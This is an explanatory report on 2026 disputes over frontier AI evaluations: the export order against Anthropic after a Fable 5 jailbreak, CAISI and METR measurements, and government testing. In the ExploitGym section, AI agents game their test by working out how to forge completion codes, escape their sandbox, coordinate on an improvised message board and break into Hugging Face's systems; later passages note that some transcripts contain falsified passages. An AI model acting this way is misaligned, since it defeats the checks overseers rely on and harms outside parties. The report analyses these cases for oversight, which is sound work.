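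The two sides describe 12 June differently. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who used to run the White House's AI policy, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) sets out his account. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic did not announce a fix until 30 June, so it could probably have met a 90-minute deadline only by withdrawing the models.

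Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

### Why an order about foreigners removed access for everyone

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect without a published rule or public comment. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China.

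Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. In it, he cited two powers, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second covers exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick nevertheless applied the licence requirement to foreign nationals of every country, and did not explain what military intelligence agencies could do with the models.

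The order also applied inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French customer in Paris and a French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices, but not a French citizen with permanent US residence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, as NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. Leaving American customers connected would have risked breaking the order whenever a foreign national logged in.

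It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the Commerce Department lacked this power.

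The department could reply that a model's answers may count as controlled technology if they contain information needed for cyberattacks, which is one reason Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers its authority plausible. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any kind of answer. The department could also argue that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on huge numbers of its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is already exempt from the deemed export rule, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

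An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide whether it did.

### What evidence became public?

| Evidence | What the public could see |
|---|---|
| Amazon's report on Fable 5 | Descriptions by people who had read it |
| Lutnick's letter of 12 June | The text, which Bloomberg published four days later |
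| The government's assessment of the risk | Officials' general statements |
| Anthropic's tests of other models | A summary of the results, with the models' names |
| Government tests of Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic's one-sentence summary |
| Suspected Chinese access | News reports based on unnamed sources |

The best-informed outside account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first programme for rewarding people who report software flaws. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert who had read it.

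### Was it a jailbreak?

Sacks said the researchers had jailbroken Fable 5 by getting past the guardrails that separate it from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Moussouris disagreed, writing "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026). She argued that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work, which a good model should do.

Anthropic took a position between these two. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard but classed the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and the company made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution.

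More serious jailbreaks get the model to do something dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, so a criminal might get help with one step of an attack and then be stuck. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours and could help with every step. Anthropic said that, as of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Anthropic's description seems the most accurate. Moussouris herself writes that Fable 5 refused an earlier request for related help, so its safeguards did cover this kind of work. Her objection is that the safeguards shouldn't cover it.

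### Could other models have given the same help?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

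An administration official gave Axios a different reason for treating Anthropic's models differently, saying that no other model exceeded the level Mythos had set. The official was comparing everything the models can do, whereas Anthropic compared only what the researchers had obtained. Mythos 5 could be far more dangerous than GPT-5.5 even if this technique got nothing from it that GPT-5.5 couldn't also produce.

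Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little extra help, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced. According to Moussouris, the researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves. If even a small model can handle these tasks, success on them doesn't show whether the technique would also unlock abilities that only Mythos 5 has, just as a saturated test can't separate strong models. Testers would have to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but the results it published cover only the tasks in Amazon's report.

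### How serious was the possible harm?

Sacks argued that a bypass enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" had to be serious. Lutnick said he feared that foreign military intelligence agencies could use the models. According to unnamed sources, officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

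The US government also worried that adversaries might steal the model's weights, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Cutting off ordinary users does little to prevent theft, because they never have access to the weights. Keeping foreign employees away from the models might help more, though it could exclude some of the engineers needed to fix the safeguards.

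Anthropic and Moussouris thought the harm was small because defenders do the same kind of work every day. Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they supported the letter. The letter shows that many experts consider such models valuable for defence, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous this finding was.

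The answers in Amazon's report probably could not have caused much harm by themselves. The technique might have been dangerous if it had also worked on harder targets, but no public evidence shows that it did.

### Did it justify withdrawing the models?

A short pause can be reasonable even if the jailbreak later proves minor. Suppose that keeping a model offline costs its developer and customers $50 million a day, and that attackers with full access to its abilities would do $5 billion of damage a day. Officials should then want a pause as long as they see more than a 1% chance that the jailbreak gives attackers that access. Once tests bring the chance below 1%, each extra day offline costs more than it saves.

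Officials told reporters that the order was a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's response to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

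Anthropic replied in its statement on the order that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases if the standard applied to every developer, because every safeguard in use has such weaknesses. This objection is strong against a rule covering every model with a narrow jailbreak, but weaker against one limited to models with exceptional hacking abilities, which is roughly what the administration official described.

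Anthropic objected to the process behind the order, not to the government having the power to stop a release. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties two days before the order. The company thought the process should be set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary by a privacy professionals' association, similarly suggests that the order may have been a contested safety intervention carried out with the wrong legal tool.

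The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 over the jailbreak is particularly weak. Only vetted partners had that version, and they already had permission to use more of its abilities, so a way past Fable 5's filters changed little for them. Even for Fable 5, officials could have dealt with the uncertainty by asking for a brief pause and specifying what tests would end it, which would have been much less disruptive than an open-ended order.

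### What changed before the models returned?

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline. In the letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and he reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). He removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.

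The main technical change was a new classifier for Fable 5, which Anthropic says blocks the technique described in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. Anthropic also says that government researchers at CAISI found both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had prompted the order, "extraordinarily strong".

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. A user may therefore still get much the same help, subject to Opus 4.8's own safeguards. The change would reduce risk more if the technique could also have given users access to abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

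The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. If users make a million legitimate coding requests a day and attackers make 100, wrongly blocking another 1% of the legitimate requests would mean 10,000 more blocked each day to stop at most 100 malicious ones. That could be worth it if the attackers would otherwise do great damage, but not if they could get the same answer elsewhere. Moussouris criticises "trigger-happy guardrails" that block defenders while leaving the bugs in place.

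Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will also report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. Outside researchers can now submit jailbreaks through a public reporting programme, and a new team will monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

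### How would the proposed severity scale work?

Anthropic called the jailbreak minor and officials called it serious, but neither had an agreed standard to cite. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes it as a way for companies and governments to discuss these risks. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

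Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add the scores to get an initial level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

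If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, because other models could do everything in the report. An official who suspected that the technique could also unlock Mythos-level abilities would score it much higher for capability gain. Both sides could have used the scale to see exactly where they disagreed, but they would have needed more tests to find out who was right. The scale also doesn't specify the level at which a government should order a withdrawal.

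The scores also depend on when a jailbreak is assessed. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then, before other tools could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. That is sensible for a flaw that defenders have had years to fix. But if the baseline rises because rival models have become equally dangerous, each new jailbreak can look harmless while total risk grows, which is the problem Ziosi and colleagues identified with shifting baselines.

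### Did politics drive the order?

Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation no US business had received before, and the company challenged the designation in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

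Rozenshtein notes that the government also reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were extremely hawkish about national security. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the earlier disputes.

There is also evidence that officials had a real security concern before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model. The company then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having links to China. A source close to Anthropic said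 the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. This concern helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5 and was about foreign access, neither of which makes much sense as a response to Fable 5's weak filter.

But if officials already wanted controls, the jailbreak may have been more an opportunity to issue the order than the reason for it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. Lutnick sent his letter the day after Jassy's call, so any evaluation was very quick or already under way.

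Officials sought limits on the release of GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI's chief executive was on much better terms with the president, which is some evidence against a purely political motive. But they asked for a staggered launch, which is far milder than a recall.

The security concern was probably real, but distrust of Anthropic probably made officials quicker to impose controls. Their complaint that the company lacked "seriousness" was about its attitude as much as its model. The public evidence doesn't show whether they would have given more than 90 minutes to a company they trusted.

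On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard, requested the results, and asked what would have to change before he restored access. Results showing that Amazon's technique drew much more dangerous help from Fable 5 than from rival models would support the government's case. If the models performed about the same, officials would have to explain why they restricted only Anthropic's.

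## Which other results have been misread or disputed?

The argument over Fable 5 was about how far to generalise from a few successful answers. With other results, the problem was in the test itself or in the choice of what to compare.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. It switched off the usual filters to find out the most its models could do (OpenAI, 2026). It also cut the test environment off from the internet, except for a channel for installing software. Models working as agents got out through that channel, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

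Many of these agents had tasks they probably couldn't do. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. The test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. The agents improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved.

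Passes weren't reliable either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had worked out within hours how to forge the codes that prove a task is complete. They didn't use forged codes because they thought the scorer would check how they had got them. It didn't, so a forged code would presumably have counted as a pass. A score from these runs could be too low because of impossible tasks or too high because of forged passes, and nobody could correct it without reading what the agents had done.

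OpenAI concluded in its first statement that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions and that the hacking abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems. The second conclusion is sound even though the test was invalid. A forged code would show little about the skill ExploitGym measures, but the models needed real skill to break into Hugging Face, which was a working company and not an exercise.

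Wijk and colleagues disagreed with the first conclusion. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI with access to more than a thousand transcripts, and found that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any important removals.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' cyber capability should not have surprised anyone, because several other tests had already pointed to it. It was more surprising that the models used it. A capability threshold would not have captured that, because it describes what a model can do rather than what it will do when it gets stuck.

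The break-in also doesn't measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. Sol took part, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. About 700 agents shared what they learned during the attack, so the episode doesn't show how often one criminal using one model would succeed.

OpenAI responded to worries about its products with a new test, in which it gave models the instructions and tools it uses in production. Their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold, though this result is preliminary. It is somewhat reassuring about accidents, but much weaker evidence of safety when a user wants an attack and tries to get around the safeguards.

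The most damaging misreading may have come before the break-in. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared software service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

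OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available to customers.

### How far behind are DeepSeek and Kimi?

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company's own results suggested that it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. But CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, ran nine tests in five fields and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

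CAISI combined the results on a scale where each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. The intervals are at the 95% level.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software, unpublished test | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning, semi-private test | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Software, public test | 74% | 79% | 81% |
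| Science, two tests | 74% and 90% | 72% and 91% | 79% and 96% |
| Mathematics, three tests | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |
| Combined score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and came within five points on two more. Almost all of the gap comes from the tests in the first three rows. Those three tests carried half the weight in DeepSeek's combined score because CAISI weighted each field equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each. The gap would probably have been smaller if all nine tests had equal weight, and the ±28 interval doesn't account for this choice of weighting.

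CAISI had some good answers to the charge that it picked tests to make DeepSeek's model look bad. It committed to its set of tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one science test to rule out a faulty setup. DeepSeek was also unlikely to have trained on two of the three decisive tests. A model that does well on familiar public tests but badly on new ones is probably weaker than its published scores suggest.

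The hacking result still warrants caution because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the puzzles and limited each attempt to a million tokens, weighted by type. McFadyen and colleagues found that hacking scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. CAISI applied the same limit to every model, but it could have lowered some models' scores more than others'.

CAISI's cost comparison also depended on which American model it chose. In 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models worse than American ones on cost as well as performance. For V4, it considered only American models that were neither significantly worse nor significantly more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, so the result doesn't show how their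 costs compare on harder tasks.

With Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, the problem was a difference in safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 did not achieve full control of its target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. It completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best models. With so few attempts, one success is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

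The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards disabled, which is the right way to compare raw ability, and officials need that comparison to decide whether China is catching up. But the public versions of those models have safeguards switched on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A comparison of what an ordinary user could get from each model might have put Kimi K3 ahead, and officials worried about criminals need that comparison instead.

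The distinction matters for the reported exemption of open models from the US review, because one argument for the exemption is that these models lag behind. A lagging model can still add more risk than a stronger one if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

The public dispute is mostly over the difference between DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's. DeepSeek published first, so it was not responding to CAISI's report. Neither evaluation is known to have changed a release. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for making the model's weights public.

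### Twelve hours of work, or seven, or sixty-six

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measurement of AI progress, and many people have read far too much into them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that "length" means how long a skilled person would take. The model usually works several times faster.

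METR gives each model around 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task several times. It then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks that take a person up to about 1.2 hours.

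Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval is so wide because the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure. METR reports in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

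If a regulator required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above eight hours, Opus 4.6 would need them, at 11 hours 59 minutes. But METR (2026) also recalculated the figure without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and got 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the difference reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Both calculations are reasonable, so the regulator's decision would depend on the choice between them.

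Readers have drawn much broader conclusions from the chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists cite it as proof that human-level AI is close, people worried about safety cite it as a sign of doom, and chief executives are changing strategy in case AI replaces whole departments. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI has replaced or how likely an AI takeover is.

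One of the original paper's main authors corrected several of these readings in a post for METR (2026). Horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. If that ratio held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour software horizon would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes on visual computer tasks. The test tasks are also clearly defined and self-contained, while a real job involves colleagues, partly stated goals and knowledge of past events. And a 50% chance of success is not enough for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

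Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that at 80% reliability the METR-style horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from scores on another index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by noise alone.

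METR has accepted part of the criticism, and in March 2026 it fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It defends the trend rather than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, supports this defence, finding that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

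Even the trend in time horizons can be misread. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The growth rate also depends on the period measured. METR gives a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, but horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the first paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies horizons by three or four and the second by about eleven.

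METR has since broadened its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new measurements. These include longer tasks and some that need judgement, where models did worse than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The changes affect how people should read the chart, but no developer is known to have reversed a release decision because of them.

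### Asking the staff

When tests saturate, a company may survey its employees instead. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, and METR found the survey inadequate. Anthropic did not cite METR's review when it became less confident about this kind of risk in August, and no decision about Opus 4.6 is known to have changed.

Staff opinion has some value because employees use the model on the untidy, long-running work that tests leave out, and they might notice a change in ability before anyone has built a test for it. But they know that a "yes" could lead to costly safeguards, and they may own shares in the company.

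They also talk to each other. If their answers have a correlation of 0.3, the usual formula for overlapping samples gives

16 / (1 + 15 × 0.3) ≈ 2.9

so 16 answers are worth about as much as three independent ones. Even if three independent people all agreed, up to 63% of their colleagues could disagree at the usual 95% confidence level. The correlation here is invented, but a value well above zero seems likely among people who share an office and a set of tools.

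What staff are asked may matter more than how many are asked. A model could greatly speed up research without replacing any one researcher, as a good laboratory instrument does. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Staff could truthfully say that a model could not replace a junior colleague and still miss an effect of that size.

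METR's November update used staff judgement better. METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed, and considered none of them useful. This verdict is still an opinion, but it is about specific work that others can inspect. It would be stronger if the researchers scored human designs alongside the models' without knowing which were which.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | Case | What the result can still support | What would help most |
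|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid test | ExploitGym at OpenAI | Claims about the abilities the models used to cheat | Reading the logs and removing impossible tasks |
| Unfair comparison | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 | A ranking under the conditions tested | Repeating the ranking with other weights, and with safeguards on |
| Overextended conclusion | METR's time horizons | The rate of progress on software tasks | Testing the kind of work that the decision concerns |
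| Weak substitute for a test | Anthropic's staff survey | A warning that heavy users have noticed a change | Blind grading of the model's work |

"Unfair" here means unsuited to a particular question, and doesn't imply that CAISI cheated. Some earlier disputes also fit these categories. OpenAI's proxy tests of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy were a weak substitute, and anyone who judged all of Fable 5's abilities from Amazon's few tasks drew too broad a conclusion. Repeating the same tasks would not have fixed any of these errors, because repetition reduces only chance variation.

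Outsiders can catch some of these problems from published documents. CAISI disclosed its weights and token limits, and METR publishes its intervals and analysis code, so a careful reader can redo the argument. An invalid test is much harder to spot without the logs. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts from agents that had used the message board and found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

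The EU's Code of Practice requires a provider to send the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant test. If 7% of a test's transcripts contained falsified passages, five samples would have about a 30% chance of including at least one such transcript. The Office would need 42 samples to raise that chance to 95%, and would still have to notice the falsification.

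## What do government testers' findings change when testers cannot block a release?

Government testers' findings have led developers to repair safeguards, but the repairs were voluntary. Neither Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) nor the US Commerce Department's testing centre can order a company to fix a flaw or delay a launch. It is hard to tell how often companies act on the findings, because the findings and the fixes often stay private.

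### How AISI gets a model, and who sees the results

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, and giving it that power would take new legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Developers therefore decide whether AISI sees a model before release, which version it gets and for how long.

A developer's options depend on whether testers find a weakness in a model's safeguards or a dangerous capability. Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that AISI tested the cyber, biological and chemical capabilities of one developer's models and also tried to break through the developer's safeguards. If testers find a jailbreak, engineers have a specific problem to fix, but if they find that a model is very good at hacking, there is nothing to patch, and the developer has to restrict access, add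 safeguards or accept the risk.

The developer sees the findings and has some control over what the public learns. In the case the Future of Life Institute describes, evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. The company also published its own summary of the evaluators' main findings.

Ministers and Parliament get broader conclusions. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told MPs that, according to AISI's tests, the length of cyber task frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). In November AISI warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a published letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

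No British law requires a developer to respond to a finding, act on it or postpone a release. A finding might still create a duty elsewhere. For example, a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice could have to update its Model Report because of an AISI test.

### Fixes that followed a finding

The best-documented changes are repairs to safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the US centre, then called CAISI, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that AISI had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led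 to changes.

Anthropic gave a similar account that month. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and the company said it had restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness instead of blocking that one technique.

These accounts come from the companies, which have good reason to publicise cases where they responded well. But the accounts are specific enough to show that testers without legal powers can influence what companies do. Citing a government annual report, Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. That total doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many the developers fixed.

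Release plans that changed because of a government test are harder to find. GPT-5.6 is a possible case, but OpenAI never described the changes it made during its talks with officials. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC story, cited two unnamed people as saying that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. The story does not link the policy to any particular test result.

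The June order against Fable 5 followed a specific finding from Amazon, not from the government's testers, and it relied on export-control powers that those testers do not have.

### How often do companies respond?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the most systematic attempt to answer this question. Its four researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted each distinct finding, picked out the adverse ones that a developer's own framework would treat as a credible hazard, and searched for a public response.

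| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

Only 25 of the 179 significant findings received a response, meaning that the company documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

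The 86% could therefore overstate the share of findings that companies ignored. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without crediting the tester, would count as not having responded. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, the actual response rate would be 102 out of 179, or 57%, instead of 14%. Private fixes may well be common, because companies have little incentive to advertise a weakness.

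Poor record-keeping probably also lowers the count of changes credited to testers. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. A company that doesn't name its testers is unlikely to credit them with a particular change.

The sample would also miss a jailbreak that AISI found before release and the developer fixed, if neither published anything about it. The study also combines government testers with academics, who often study a model after its release and may have no contact with the company. AISI's own response rate could be much higher than 14%, but we can't calculate it from these combined totals.

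For six in seven significant findings in the study, a regulator relying on public documents could not tell whether the company had fixed the problem, disagreed with the tester or never read the report. The researchers found some documented government policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The Belfer researchers compare this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies more consistent. A modest version would require companies to reply in writing. This would not stop any release, but it would show which of the 154 findings companies had acted on.

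### AISI loses access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico reporting summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official gave two reasons for the request: "Because they're American companies", and to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

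Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test the new models, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

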